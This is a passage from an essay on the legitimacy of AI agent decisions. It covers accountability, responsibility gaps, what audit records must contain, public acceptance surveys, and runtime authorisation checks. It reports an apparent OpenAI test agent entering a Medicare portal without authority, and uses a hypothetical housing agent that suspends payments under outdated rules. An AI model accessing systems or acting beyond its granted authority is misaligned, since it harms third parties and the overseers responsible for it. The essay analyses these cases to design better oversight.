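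The hearing soon led to proposals. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that on 12 October the committee wrote to Albanese recommending that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report on safety and incidents. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its own review and said it would set up a regulator that can impose penalties, under a bill it plans to introduce in 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the wording, which is more cautious than some of the headlines and says the government should "consider" mandatory reporting by a deadline and explore protections for companies that promptly report incidents and near misses.

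Those protections would give up some of the consequences in Bovens's definition to get more of the explanation. That is probably worthwhile for near misses, because outsiders would otherwise never hear of them. It is less worthwhile when the company has already harmed somebody, unless the victim can still claim compensation.

### Whether somebody must be able to answer

An action can be legitimate even if nobody has to account for it, though some people hold otherwise. An honest acquittal by a properly chosen jury is a clear case of legitimate power, yet the jury gives no reasons for it, and in England and the United States nobody can punish the jurors for their verdict.

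But jurors are spared from answering for their verdicts because fear of the consequences might push them towards convicting. Other people, including the judge, also answer for much of what surrounds a verdict. There is no similar reason to spare a housing agent. So a weaker claim still holds: whoever sets up a power over other people should make sure somebody answers for its use, unless there is a good reason not to. If the council can't name that person when it switches the agent on, something is wrong with every suspension the agent then makes.

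An action's legitimacy depends on the accountability arrangements in place when the agent acts, not on what happens to them later. If a fire destroys a housing office's files in July, nobody may be able to explain a suspension made in June, but the fire doesn't make a rightful suspension wrongful.

### Whether answering for an action repairs it

OpenAI apologised, tightened its monitoring and sent an executive to answer questions, but none of this retroactively authorised the agent to open the files in June. A principal can sometimes ratify what its agent did without authority, but the files belonged to Services Australia, which wasn't the agent's principal. Services Australia could forgive OpenAI, but that would still treat opening the files as wrong.

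Accounting for an action afterwards doesn't make it legitimate. If it did, a rich company could do whatever it liked and pay the fine. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, whom Bot Mutiny quotes, thinks fines have already failed for roughly this reason. AI companies are so wealthy that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough", and he wants the people in charge to be criminally liable. That might deter them better, but it wouldn't make a break-in legitimate either.

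Accountability can still prevent further wrongs. From 12 August to 10 September, Services Australia was running a portal without knowing about a weakness that OpenAI was aware of. Prompt notice couldn't have undone the access, but the agency would have known about the weakness four weeks earlier. An operator that finds out what went wrong and shows outsiders that it has fixed the problem also has a better claim to run its next test. In the housing case, a full explanation might protect other families from the same mistake.

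### Whether accountability can create legitimacy

The opposite view is that accountability presupposes legitimacy and so can't create it, because a forum needs some legitimacy of its own before it can hold anyone to account. A crowd might surround a housing officer in the street, demand an explanation, find it unconvincing and smash her car windows. Those are the steps of holding someone to account, but the crowd has only bullied her, because it had no right to judge or punish her.

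An action doesn't have to be legitimate to be examined afterwards. Courts try burglars for entering houses they had no right to enter, and the Australian committee could question OpenAI about something nobody had authorised.

It is harder to say whether accountability can create legitimacy. Suppose that after a flood, volunteers whom nobody elected open a school hall as a shelter and decide who sleeps where. After a few days, the residents start meeting every evening, ask the volunteers to explain their decisions and replace two of them. Because of these meetings, the volunteers seem by the second week to have a right to make these decisions, which they lacked on the first night.

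This works because the residents could remove the volunteers, so keeping them on amounted to authorising them. Without that power, accountability does much less to make actions legitimate. An army that annexes a town doesn't gain the right to govern it by opening a complaints office, even if the office handles complaints carefully. Lazar's objection to the Facebook Oversight Board was similar, since users can't remove the company that set it up. Even the residents' meetings didn't retroactively authorise what the volunteers did on the first night. If the volunteers were entitled to assign beds then, it was because of the emergency.

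### Responsibility gaps

In the Medicare case, it was fairly obvious who should be held accountable. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that with learning machines, there may sometimes be nobody who can be held accountable.

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they could foresee and control it.
2. A machine that learns as it operates will do some things that neither its makers nor its users could foresee or control.
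3. The machine can't be responsible itself.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the things it does.

Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in 2007. He thought it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commanding officer for a killing that the weapon chose, and pointless to punish the weapon. He also thought that somebody must be responsible for deaths in war, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

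The weak point is the first premise. If you let a large dog loose in a playground and it bites a child, you are responsible even if you couldn't foresee which child, because you knew that something of the sort could happen and could have used a lead. OpenAI presumably didn't foresee a visit to a Medicare portal. But according to Information Age, it was testing an agent without the usual safeguards of its public models, and the agent could reach other people's websites. Somebody at OpenAI made these choices and can explain them. Deborah Johnson has similarly argued that responsibility gaps aren't inevitable, because people decide how to divide responsibility for the machines they build.

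So designers, deployers and operators remain answerable for their decisions, such as what to build, where to use it, which warnings to act on and when to stop. This reply is strong, but it leaves two difficulties.

Several people may have contributed to the damage in small ways. In the housing case, a councillor assumed that officers would pass on the March policy, the officers assumed that the engineers would hear about it, and the engineers had no reason to ask. Each has a partial excuse, and the blame can easily fall on whoever was nearest. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The obvious remedy is to decide in advance who will be accountable, and to choose someone with real power over the system rather than a junior officer who only watches a screen.

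Accidents can also happen after everyone has taken proper care. Then perhaps nobody deserves blame, and that part of the gap is real, but the operator can still owe an explanation and compensation. The Australian review's idea of a "failure to prevent" offence comes close to making this distinction. It would apply when a company is responsible for developing a model that does harm and "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm", as Bot Mutiny quotes it. A prosecutor wouldn't have to show that anyone intended or foresaw the particular action. A company that had taken reasonable steps would commit no offence, but a separate rule could still make it pay. As worded, the offence would cover only developers, so it would not apply to a council that bought a sound agent and ran it carelessly.

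### What a record must contain

An operator can accept that it must explain an action and still be unable to. OpenAI's statement that its models "took actions we did not intend" explains little. A fuller explanation depends on whether someone can work out what happened from the records.

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, asks when a record can support a legal finding about an action. The proposal covers yes-or-no findings about particular events, such as whether an agent's authority was valid when the agent used it. It leaves out judgements about a whole pattern of behaviour, such as whether a system is fair. Let $D$ be the true answer to such a question and $E$ the record. The record can answer the question only if there is some procedure $f$ such that

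$$f(E) = D$$

in every case the question covers. If two different histories would leave exactly the same record, and the answer is yes in one and no in the other, no such procedure exists.

Suppose the housing agent's log for 3 June contains the entry "09:14, payment suspended, household 4417, permitted". The entry does not record whether the household had children or whether an officer had consented, so an investigator could not tell from it whether the suspension broke the March policy.

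Janssen argues that a record must sort events into the categories the law uses, such as "protected data" or "household with children", and must include the relation on which a finding depends, for example that a particular consent came before a particular suspension and applied to it.

| Finding | What a bare log shows | What the record must add |
|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the controlled environment? | The agent sent something | What kind of data it was, and whether the channel led outside |
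| Could a person have intervened? | The action went ahead | Who had the authority to stop it, and how long they had |
| Did an information barrier hold? | One agent read a file and another sent a message | Which side each was on, and whether the message drew on the file |
| Was delegated authority valid when used? | The agent used it | Who granted it, its limits, any withdrawal, and the times of each |

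Both additions are needed, because a record can show a leak only if it identifies which data the law protects and traces where that data went. Making the log tamper-proof proves that nobody has altered the line about household 4417, but that line still contains no reference to children.

The argument is less surprising than its notation makes it seem, because Janssen defines a bare log as one that lacks the categories and relations, and it follows from that definition that the log can't supply them. Janssen concedes that the criterion may be trivial if the records that organisations already keep contain both, and proposes an experiment that would help to settle this. Three panels of experts would judge the same cases, one using a bare log, one using a log that also traces where information came from, and one using a full record. If the first panel did as well as the third, the criterion would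 be false or trivial. The paper reports no results yet.

Janssen also claims only that these features are necessary. A record can have both and still be incomplete or wrong. The housing agent would have written "permitted" because it was still using the January rules. An investigator therefore needs a dated record of the council's policies from a source other than the agent.

A related problem in the Medicare case is proving that something didn't happen. OpenAI said that it found "no evidence" that its agent had seen patients' records, but that is reassuring only to the extent that OpenAI's own records would have shown it. Services Australia sensibly checked its own logs to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI's email described. Reconstructing events so late is also expensive. OpenAI told Australians in October that it was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing about 50 petabytes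 of data for similar incidents, partly with its own AI models. By then it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide.

### How easily a record can look sufficient

*DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tests how often simple rules wrongly count the presence of a record as proof. Its 64 invented cases cover eight kinds of record, such as signed delegation chains and logs of an agent's reasoning, each in one complete version and seven damaged ones. A damaged version might lack the policy that applied, or name two different people as the action's approver. Only the eight complete cases contain enough information to answer the question about the decision.

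| Rule for accepting a record as sufficient | Cases accepted | Wrongly accepted, as a share of all 64 |
|---|---|---|
| There is a trace of the decision | 56 | 48 (75%) |
| There is a record in a valid format | 56 | 48 (75%) |
| There is a ledger entry, such as a signed one | 40 | 32 (50%) |
| All four items on a checklist of documents are there | 8 | 0 |
| The record passes a check designed for its kind | 8 | 0 |
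| Solozobov's scorer, which looks at each fact separately | 8 | 0 |

The three loosest rules accepted every case that was missing either the evidence of delegation or the policy. These are the gaps that matter most for determining whether an agent still had authority.

The percentages are weak evidence about real organisations. Solozobov built seven-eighths of the cases to be insufficient, so a rule that accepted everything would have been wrong 87.5% of the time, and the right answers came from fixed rules written for the benchmark. Solozobov's own scorer did not clearly outperform the alternatives. It accepted the same number of cases as the two stricter rules, and it judged individual facts correctly only 56.25% of the time, falling to 25% for what the agent had been allowed to do and had actually done. Solozobov acknowledges these limits and warns that passing the benchmark wouldn't show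 that a record is legally adequate.

The housing agent's log would pass the loosest test because it records the suspension, but it lacks the policy in force on 3 June and any sign that an officer consented. If the council had kept a dated list of its housing policies and logged which version the agent was using, an auditor comparing the two in April could have seen that the agent was still applying January's rules, two months before it stopped this family's rent.

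## Acceptance by the people affected

People accept decisions for many reasons that have nothing to do with whether the decision was rightful. The tenant might respond to the missing payment by borrowing the rent from a sister, and the council could then truthfully say that the person affected had accepted its decision, even if the neighbours were furious. But a tenant may accept even a decision they think is wrong if attending an appeal would mean losing a day's wages.

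### What surveys of legitimacy measure

Researchers can ask people about several attitudes to a power, which are easy to mix up because they tend to rise and fall together.

| Attitude | What a survey might ask a tenant | Why someone who denies the council's right might still say yes |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to comply | Will you go along with the agent's decision? | An appeal would take too long |
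| Satisfaction | Are you happy with how the council handled your case? | The agent decided in their favour |
| Trust | Can you rely on the agent to get cases right? | It has a good record |
| Belief in rightfulness | Is the council entitled to decide cases this way? | They wouldn't, unless they misread the question |

Only the last question measures perceived legitimacy. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers a similar question. On a five-point scale, belief that an employer using AI in hiring has the right to decide this way averaged 2.85, slightly below the midpoint, and intention to apply to such employers averaged 3.24. The two answers were strongly correlated (r = 0.65), but about 150 people doubted the employers' right and meant to apply anyway, so an employer that judged its legitimacy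 by the number of applications would have counted them as supporters.

Other researchers combine several questions. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) asked Facebook users whether they were satisfied with a decision, whether they trusted the process behind it, whether that process could be fair and impartial, whether Facebook should keep using it, and whether the process should have the authority to decide. Most of these questions came from research on courts by the political scientist James Gibson and others. Gibson was interested in "diffuse support", the goodwill that leads people to tolerate decisions they dislike. For example, the US Supreme Court's standing didn't measurably fall after it settled the disputed presidential election of 2000. Answers to the five questions were strongly correlated, so adding them up is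 reasonable, but the total can't distinguish someone who trusts a process from someone who thinks it has the right to decide.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI, nearly 60% of which relied on surveys. It found that researchers often use "attitude", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably, although the terms mean different things. The average paper used the word "trust" more than 100 times, but only about a tenth of the papers focused on trust.

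### Whether people care about procedure or results

In the Facebook experiment, 93 American users each judged four decisions to remove a post or leave it up. The researchers randomly attributed one decision each to a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts and a jury of users. Expert panels scored 1.7 points higher than juries and 1.8 points higher than algorithms on a scale with a 20-point range. The researchers had expected juries to score highest because juries are democratic.

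Agreement with the decision mattered far more. People whose view of the post matched the outcome rated the process about 7.4 points higher than people whose view directly opposed it. That gap is probably larger than it would be for everyday decisions, because the researchers chose posts that divided people and one of their five questions was about satisfaction with the decision. But the pattern was consistent when they analysed each question separately. If agreement affects belief this strongly, a council whose agent approves most payments may look legitimate to most tenants almost regardless of its procedures.

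Wang and colleagues used a conjoint experiment to try to separate the effect of procedure from the effect of results. Each job seeker chose eight times between two hiring systems whose features varied at random. The systems wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants, and differed in who made the decision and what applicants could do about it. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one changed the chance that people would choose a system.

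| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance that people chose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| It wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants instead of 30% | 28.5 |
| A human decides with the AI's help, instead of the AI alone | 27.2 |
| A human reviews the case after a rejection, if asked | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
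| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

The experiment was meant to show why people value procedure. If they value an appeal only because it corrects mistakes, they should value it more when the system makes more mistakes. An appeal could correct mistakes against 30 of every 100 qualified applicants under the worst system, but only 10 under the best. On the simplest version of this theory, people should therefore value an appeal three times as much under the worst system.

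The value of an appeal changed by only 0.1 percentage points between the lowest and highest error rates, with a 90% confidence interval from −2.0 to 2.2. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat a change of less than 5 points as negligible, so this result is evidence that the value was stable, not just a failure to find a difference. The values of the audit and the option of a human evaluation were also stable by this standard. The advantage of having a human decide was somewhat smaller at the highest error rate, which is the opposite of what the error-correction theory predicts, but that result depends on the choice of statistical model.

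Wang and colleagues think people may value procedure partly for its own sake, perhaps because it treats them with respect. They acknowledge other explanations. Applicants may doubt that an appeal would work at a company with such a bad system, or they may take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is more accurate than its stated error rate suggests.

It's also possible that people comparing two lists of features mostly count the good ones. Participants slightly preferred a human who decides after seeing the AI's suggestions to one who sees only the applicants the AI has let through. Only the first could notice a wrongful rejection, so anyone thinking about how mistakes get corrected should have cared more about the difference as mistakes became more common, but the preference didn't grow.

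The jobs were also hypothetical, the appeals cost nothing, and participants couldn't turn down both systems. Most importantly for legitimacy, participants chose the system they would rather face, which may not be the one they thought an employer had a right to use. Wang and colleagues asked about that right only for AI hiring in general, so their results can't show whether adding an appeal makes people think a system is more legitimate. The strength of people's preference for human involvement was only weakly related to whether they thought AI hiring was legitimate.

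### When the decision goes against people

Political scientists call it "losers' consent" when people accept a decision as legitimate despite having wanted a different one. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could increase it. They asked 181 Americans to vote on three proposals, such as raising the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour. Before voting, about half spent some 45 minutes telling an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. About half of the participants, chosen separately from the first group, saw a display that placed the interviewees on a scale from opposition to support and played recordings of them describing their experiences. Everyone then learned that each vote had gone against them.

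The display increased trust in the process by 0.71 standard deviations and people's sense that they understood the decision by 0.77. Its estimated effects on willingness to comply (0.34) and on feeling heard (0.29) were less than half as large, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. So a change that makes people trust a process much more may make them only slightly more willing to comply with it.

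The display did much less for people who had given an interview, raising their trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people may have felt more invested in the process and reacted worse to losing. If so, a council that consults tenants at length and then decides against them is unlikely to earn much gratitude. But each of the four groups had fewer than 50 people, and the display was compared only with showing people almost nothing about how others had voted, which is easy to improve on. The researchers also couldn't tell which parts of the display made the difference.

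The votes hadn't decided anything. The researchers fixed the results in advance so that everyone lost, and they selected the interviewees on the display so that the crowd seemed to support the outcome. This was a sensible way to run the experiment, and the recordings were genuine. But in later interviews, some people who hadn't seen the display called the process a "black box" or "rigged", and they were closer to the truth than the people whose trust the display had increased. A council could also fix a real vote and use selected interviews to make people trust the result.

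### How opinion changes over time

*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys that put the same questions to 1,514 people in Switzerland in early 2022 and to 1,488 in the summer of 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. The questions covered seven kinds of decision, from detecting fake news to releasing prisoners. Across all seven, the share of answers calling an AI decision "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%, and the share saying that only humans should decide rose from 18% to 26%. Average acceptance fell significantly for at least four of the seven decisions.

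The survey can't show that ChatGPT caused the change, because it had no comparison group that missed the news. It is also unclear what people meant by their answers. Baumann and colleagues define acceptance as willingness to use a technology, but they asked how acceptable it would be if an AI system made a decision. Someone could answer that with accuracy, cost or rights in mind.

Suppose a Swiss bank used the same lending program for those 17 months, under the same rules and with the same staff handling complaints. Over that time, the public came to want more human control over loan decisions. That change, which may have been caused by a chatbot the bank didn't use, doesn't seem to have made the program's refusals less rightful, as it would have if acceptance were what makes power rightful. The bank should still have asked what was worrying people, because news about AI might have led them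 to notice an existing problem with its program.

Neither this survey nor the three experiments tracked opinion about a particular system before and after it failed. Wang and colleagues cite a 2015 paper in which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In 2018, the same researchers found that people are much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust it, even when the adjustment is too small to improve its forecasts much.

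But giving up on a forecasting tool is very different from losing rent money because of a system you can't opt out of. To find out how its own tenants react, the council could question the same households before it introduces the agent, a few months later, and again after it admits to some wrongful suspensions.

### Making public recognition a regulatory aim

Abiri thinks regulators should try to secure public recognition as well as safety. People cooperate more readily with an authority they recognise as justified, and its policies last longer. Abiri would treat public resistance to a system as a sign that the system lacks proper authorisation, understandable reasons or a way for people to challenge it, whereas a regulator who looks only at performance may attribute the resistance to ignorance. Abiri proposes three principles for fixing these problems.

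The first principle, integration, is that institutions that people already accept as representing them should make the rules. A government would put the rules for its own systems into statutes or agency regulations. A private company whose system affects the public might have to follow a code supervised by a regulator. In the housing case, councillors rather than the company that built the agent would decide how different two addresses must be before the records count as conflicting.

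Familiarity means presenting rules and reasons in forms that people already know how to use. Abiri draws on the scholar Sheila Jasanoff's idea that each society has its own trusted ways of testing claims in public, such as court judgments or expert hearings. In practice, this would mean keeping a plain-language rulebook in one fixed place, with a log of what has changed and why. If the council had published its March policy in such a log, the tenant could have pointed on 3 June to the line requiring an officer's consent.

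Abiri's remaining principle is contestation, meaning a credible second look at a decision. An impartial reviewer would have access to the records, work to short published deadlines and be able to correct the outcome. He adds that silence shouldn't count as a refusal, and that successful challenges should change the rules as well as individual cases.

Abiri doesn't think the law can manufacture trust, and he warns of "legitimacy-washing", in which an organisation wins deference by showing off policies, training and review boards that change very little. This is a real danger because the outward forms of law can influence people on their own. He describes research in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang in which legality increased perceived legitimacy without guaranteed rights or independent courts, even for online censorship. Signs of fair treatment had a larger effect.

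Abiri says that empty procedures reduce perceived legitimacy when people realise they are only for show. When people don't realise this, a regulator who aims only at perceived legitimacy has no reason to object. Abiri clearly would object, since he wants credible representation, understandable reasons and reviews that sometimes change the result. These are good requirements, but whether an institution meets them depends on what it does, not on what the public believes about it. His principles therefore work best as a way to help people recognise power that deserves recognition.

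### Whether acceptance is evidence of legitimacy or part of it

Stone and Mittelstadt argue that the conditions for legitimacy come before beliefs about it. Residents who believe that the council has a right to use its agent believe that it meets some condition, perhaps that voters authorised it or that tenants can appeal. If the only condition were that residents believe in the council's right, their belief would not be about anything.

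Familiarity and an appearance of objectivity can also make people more likely to believe a system is legitimate without making it more legitimate. Stone and Mittelstadt add that people may be doubly reluctant to question a system when it runs on a digital platform that is part of daily life. For example, if the council puts its housing agent on the website where residents pay their taxes and report potholes, hardly anyone may think about the agent after three years. A survey might then find more support for it than in its first month, even if its claim to authority is no stronger. The large amounts of data behind such systems can also make them look more legitimate.

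Stone and Mittelstadt accept that belief can sometimes be a rough guide to legitimacy. It is probably a better guide when people know what a system does, have seen it decide against someone, and can object without losing anything. Job seekers who need work can't object that freely, and most of the residents on the council's website don't know what the system does.

The case for treating acceptance as part of legitimacy is stronger when people can act on it, as the residents of the flood shelter did when they kept most of their volunteers on. If the residents had had no way to remove the volunteers, telling a pollster that they liked them would only have expressed an opinion. An opinion can still be a good reason for someone else to act. In the 2023 Swiss survey, about 40% of people thought only humans should make decisions such as whether to release a prisoner. If a community may reserve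 some decisions for people, as Cyr suggests, a parliament could treat such a survey as a reason to reserve them by law. Until it does, the survey alone doesn't bar a prison from using software.

Stone and Mittelstadt still want researchers to measure belief in legitimacy, because operators depend on public support. They give the example of campaigners who used this dependence to press Nike and Apple over sweatshop labour. Tracking belief can also be an easy way to spot problems. If support for the housing agent collapsed among tenants whose payments it had stopped, the council should review those cases without waiting for an audit.

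### Four combinations

Suppose an elected city council bans cars from a bus lane, and a camera program fines drivers who use it. Each notice includes a photograph, and an officer considers any objection before the driver has to pay. The fines are legitimate, and although most drivers grumble, they accept that the city is entitled to fine them.

Then a newspaper wrongly reports that the camera manufacturer earns a commission on every fine, and most residents turn against the scheme. The next fine is as legitimate as the last one, though people now reject it. The city should publish its contract with the manufacturer, and residents who still dislike the scheme can vote for councillors who will end it.

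The housing suspension could be illegitimate even if the people affected accepted it. The ineligible tenant didn't object, and perhaps nobody in town had heard of the March policy. The tenant is free not to complain, but that doesn't replace the officer's judgement that the policy required, or waive the complaints of other families whose payments the agent stopped in the same way. If neighbours are outraged because they think the council should never check tenants' eligibility, their outrage doesn't make the suspension any less legitimate. If they are outraged because no officer looked at the case, they are right, but the suspension was illegitimate before they heard about it.

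The OpenAI agent's entry into the Medicare portal was illegitimate, and people rejected it. But a poll in August would have found no opposition, because the public hadn't heard about it yet.

### Whose acceptance counts

Suppose a city asks 1,000 people about robotaxis. 80% of the 900 who are current or potential passengers approve, but only 20% of the 100 who repair roads do. The city can announce that 74% of the people it asked accept the cars, even though 80% of the road workers, who work in front of the cars, don't.

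An average like this lets people who gain from a system outvote those who bear its risks. But as with consent, requiring everyone's approval would let one person stop every car. It makes more sense to ask the groups about different things. Passengers know whether the ride was comfortable, while road crews know whether cars drive into closed lanes, the problem that led California to ban Waymo from its freeways and that a survey of passengers could easily have missed. All residents, as voters, should have a say in the rules. If the people who face most of the danger object, the city should respond to their objections even when they lose the vote.

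The studies also draw on different groups. Participants in the Facebook experiment were bystanders who hadn't written the posts. Wang and colleagues asked the people a hiring system would judge, and they cite research finding that such people react differently from observers. Baumann and colleagues asked the general public, most of whom will never face a decision about their release from prison. They also found differences by gender and education that an overall average would hide. Women's acceptance of AI fell significantly for five of the seven decisions, while men's fell significantly only for loans. People with university degrees changed their views relatively little, but those with less education became more critical.

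A survey may miss some of the people affected by a decision because the decision itself excluded them. An employer that surveys its new staff about its hiring software will hear only from applicants the software let through. The council would make the same mistake if it surveyed the households now receiving housing payments, because a family that lost its payment, and then its flat, would no longer be on the list.

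## Checking legitimacy in running software

Before the housing agent stopped the payment on 3 June, it checked the household's file against its rules. It found two conflicting records and went ahead because it was still using January's rules. Engineers could make the agent check more things, and check them immediately before it acts, but the benefit would depend on what it checks.

### From access control to usage control

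Most software uses access control to decide who may do what. When a user or program asks to open a file or make a payment, the system checks whether it has permission. In the simplest version, the system checks only once, so a contractor who opens a client's files at nine can still be reading them in the afternoon, even if the contract ended at noon.

Park and Sandhu's usage control model, published in 2004, keeps checking whether access is still allowed while it is in use. Bhadane and colleagues say the model adds changeable conditions and ongoing checks. Under this model, the contractor would lose access at noon.

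This is useful for the council because a suspension can last 30 days. If a corrected record on day five makes the two records agree, the reason for the suspension is gone. An agent that rechecked every morning could restart the payment that day, but one that checked only on 3 June might leave the household without money until July.

Permission to use a function doesn't make every decision to use it valid. Bhadane and colleagues point out that an insurance agent may still have permission to issue policies when the approval for one policy no longer holds.

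### How an approval outlives its facts

In another of their examples, an agent is allowed to approve insurance payouts below $5,000 without senior review, and it approves one for $4,800. Before the money goes out, a new estimate puts the loss at $7,200. Nobody has cancelled the approval and the agent can still make payments, but this payout now needs senior review.

Bhadane and colleagues propose a controller that stores every fact and rule an approval relied on. If one of them changes, the controller marks the approval as stale and decides again. It also checks again just before the payment. The old approval stays stale even if the estimate later falls back to $4,800. This is strict, but an estimate that rises by half and then falls back should probably be reviewed again.

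Someone still has to list the relevant facts, the same difficulty the council had with its six-week-old record. When the researchers instead treated every change to a file as relevant, the controller made 74 fresh decisions and cancelled five good approvals across five test cases with 10 to 20 irrelevant events each. With a list of relevant facts, it made no fresh decisions and cancelled no good approvals. But if the list leaves out something important, a bad approval stays in force.

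The main test used 42 scripted cases. Judged by the final facts, 23 proposed actions shouldn't have gone ahead. A system that decided once, without rechecking, let 15 of them take effect. The rechecking system let through one, which was valid when the system sent it but not by the time it took effect. Rechecking also sent 14 of 43 proposals to a person, up from 5.

These figures come from a test that favored the method. The four researchers, two of whom work at a company called runctrl.ai, wrote the cases themselves and chose a comparison system that could not recheck anything. They acknowledge that an ordinary policy check just before each action could catch many of the same changes.

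Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, found that existing software for approving an agent's actions can carry out a request that is out of date. One session asked to change a file and waited for approval. Meanwhile, another session got approval and saved a newer version. When the first session's approval came through, the software checked who was asking, which file they wanted and whether anyone had revoked the permission. It didn't check whether the file had changed, so it overwrote the newer version.

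This happened in the only live run that released an unrevoked approval after the file had changed, so it shows that the failure can happen, but not how often. The researchers then stored the file's version number with each approval and compared it with the current version before writing. In 300 constructed cases, the original method made all 160 changes whose approvals were outdated. The new method blocked those 160 and still made the 140 changes whose approvals were current. A correct version comparison should produce this result, so the live failure is more informative.

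Zhang and colleagues add that the comparison and the change must happen in a single step that nothing can interrupt, because otherwise someone could save a new version between the two. They also reject a simple time limit on approvals. A short limit would cut off careful reviewers, and a long one would miss quick edits.

### Why one missing condition should stop an action

Rechecking helps only if the program responds properly to what it finds. Under Lavi's Right-to-Act rule, an action passes only if every required condition holds. Many systems use a weighted score instead.

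Suppose the housing agent gives a weight of 0.25 to each of four conditions: the evidence is sufficient, the suspension is proportionate, the timing is right and the agent has authority. It acts if the total is at least 0.7. When everything holds except authority, the score is

$$0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0 = 0.75,$$

so the agent suspends the payment without authority. Lavi's rule would block it.

Raising the threshold to 0.8 works if each condition either holds or doesn't, but the scoring systems Lavi describes also allow values in between. If the agent finds a vaguely worded email from a manager and rates its own authority at 0.2, the total rises by 0.05 to 0.8, which meets the threshold, and the suspension still goes through.

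When an action must pass every check, each added check makes the program more likely to block a proper action by mistake. If each check wrongly fails 5% of the time, independently of the others, four checks block about 19% of proper actions ($1 - 0.95^4$) and ten block about 40%. Engineers should therefore be sparing about which checks they require.

Weighing is still reasonable within a single condition. For instance, how much evidence is enough may depend on how much harm a mistake would do. But strong evidence can't make up for missing authority.

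### Authority along a chain of delegation

An agent often gets its authority through several steps and then uses another program to act. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes a way to calculate what authority is left at the end. If $K_0$ to $K_n$ are the sets of things each link in the chain may do, leaving out any permissions that have expired, the authority available for the action is their intersection:

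$$K^* = K_0 \cap K_1 \cap \dots \cap K_n.$$

Here is how that might work for the council.

| Link | What it may do |
|---|---|
| Housing director | Suspend any housing payment for up to 30 days |
| Housing agent | Suspend housing payments for up to 30 days, but only to households without children |
| Payment program | Stop any payment the council makes |
| All three together | Suspend housing payments for up to 30 days, but only to households without children |

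The intersection makes sense because nobody can pass on a power they don't have. It also stops an agent from using a tool's wider powers to go beyond a narrow instruction. The payment program could stop the staff's wages, but the agent can't use it to do that. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program tricked into misusing its wider powers.

Tallam's calculation uses the powers each link held when it delegated them, not the ones it holds now. Suppose the director could suspend payments to families with children and passed that power to the agent in January, but the council withdrew it from the director in March. The calculation would still include the power until the agent's permission expired. Tallam requires every permission to have an expiry date and recommends renewing long-running ones. Monthly renewal would have removed the power by June, provided somebody had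 updated the director's powers, but a year-long permission would still include it. It seems safer to check each link's current powers as well.

Tallam reports that a small implementation calculated the intersection correctly in every trial and made decisions in millionths of a second. It hasn't yet been fully tested with live agents. The calculation also doesn't check whether the first link rightfully holds the powers listed for it. If a landlord has no right to evict a tenant but the software lists eviction among the landlord's powers, every later link can inherit that power.

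### AgentEnvelope and legitimacy as a recorded state

AgentEnvelope, McPhillips's draft on signed commands for machines, keeps a record of each command's legitimacy separate from its signature. For the warehouse robot sent to the wrong bay for a trolley, the record lists the assumed location of the trolley, the policy that applies, the evidence and an expiry time five minutes later. If the evaluator, a separate service, suspends the order, the signature can still help an investigator prove who gave it.

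McPhillips also recommends letting a machine refuse an order but not renew its own authority. In the example, the robot sees where the trolley really is, but the evaluator won't approve a new order until it has matching reports from a warehouse feed and a dock safety controller. By the same principle, the housing agent couldn't decide for itself that a six-week-old record was recent enough.

Independent confirmation is harder to get than the example suggests. Two systems that rely on the same faulty camera will give the same wrong answer. The draft lists forged evidence, replayed old evidence, and a compromised evaluator among the risks.

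AgentEnvelope is an individual's draft, not a standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, accepts such drafts without endorsing them. McPhillips's draft, dated 31 August 2026, is an independent submission and describes software from his own company. Publication by that route wouldn't make it a standard.

### Permit, refuse or cannot determine

A program that can answer only yes or no has to guess when it lacks information. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Barak Or, 2026), a review of runtime checks for robots and vehicles, describes a cautious alternative in which the program allows an action only if it would be acceptable in every situation consistent with its evidence.

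The council could use a version with three results. The agent permits a suspension if the rules allow it in every situation consistent with the evidence, and refuses if they allow it in none. If they allow it in only some of those situations, the result is "cannot determine".

Suppose the council rebuilds its agent this way. A suspension now requires two official records that conflict and, if the household has children, an officer's consent to that suspension. A record more than two weeks old no longer counts as evidence of the household's present circumstances. The agent must also confirm that it has the latest policy in the council's register. In the table, its rules are up to date and both records are recent unless a row says otherwise.

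| What the agent finds | Result | Fact that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| The records conflict, and there are no children | Permit | Nothing is missing |
| The records conflict, there are children, and an officer has consented | Permit | The consent |
| The records conflict, there are children, and no officer has consented | Refuse | The missing consent |
| The records conflict, but one is six weeks old, and there are no children | Cannot determine | The age of the record |
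| The records conflict, no officer has consented, and the file doesn't mention children either way | Cannot determine | The gap in the file |
| The same gap in the file, but an officer has consented | Permit | The consent, which is enough with or without children |
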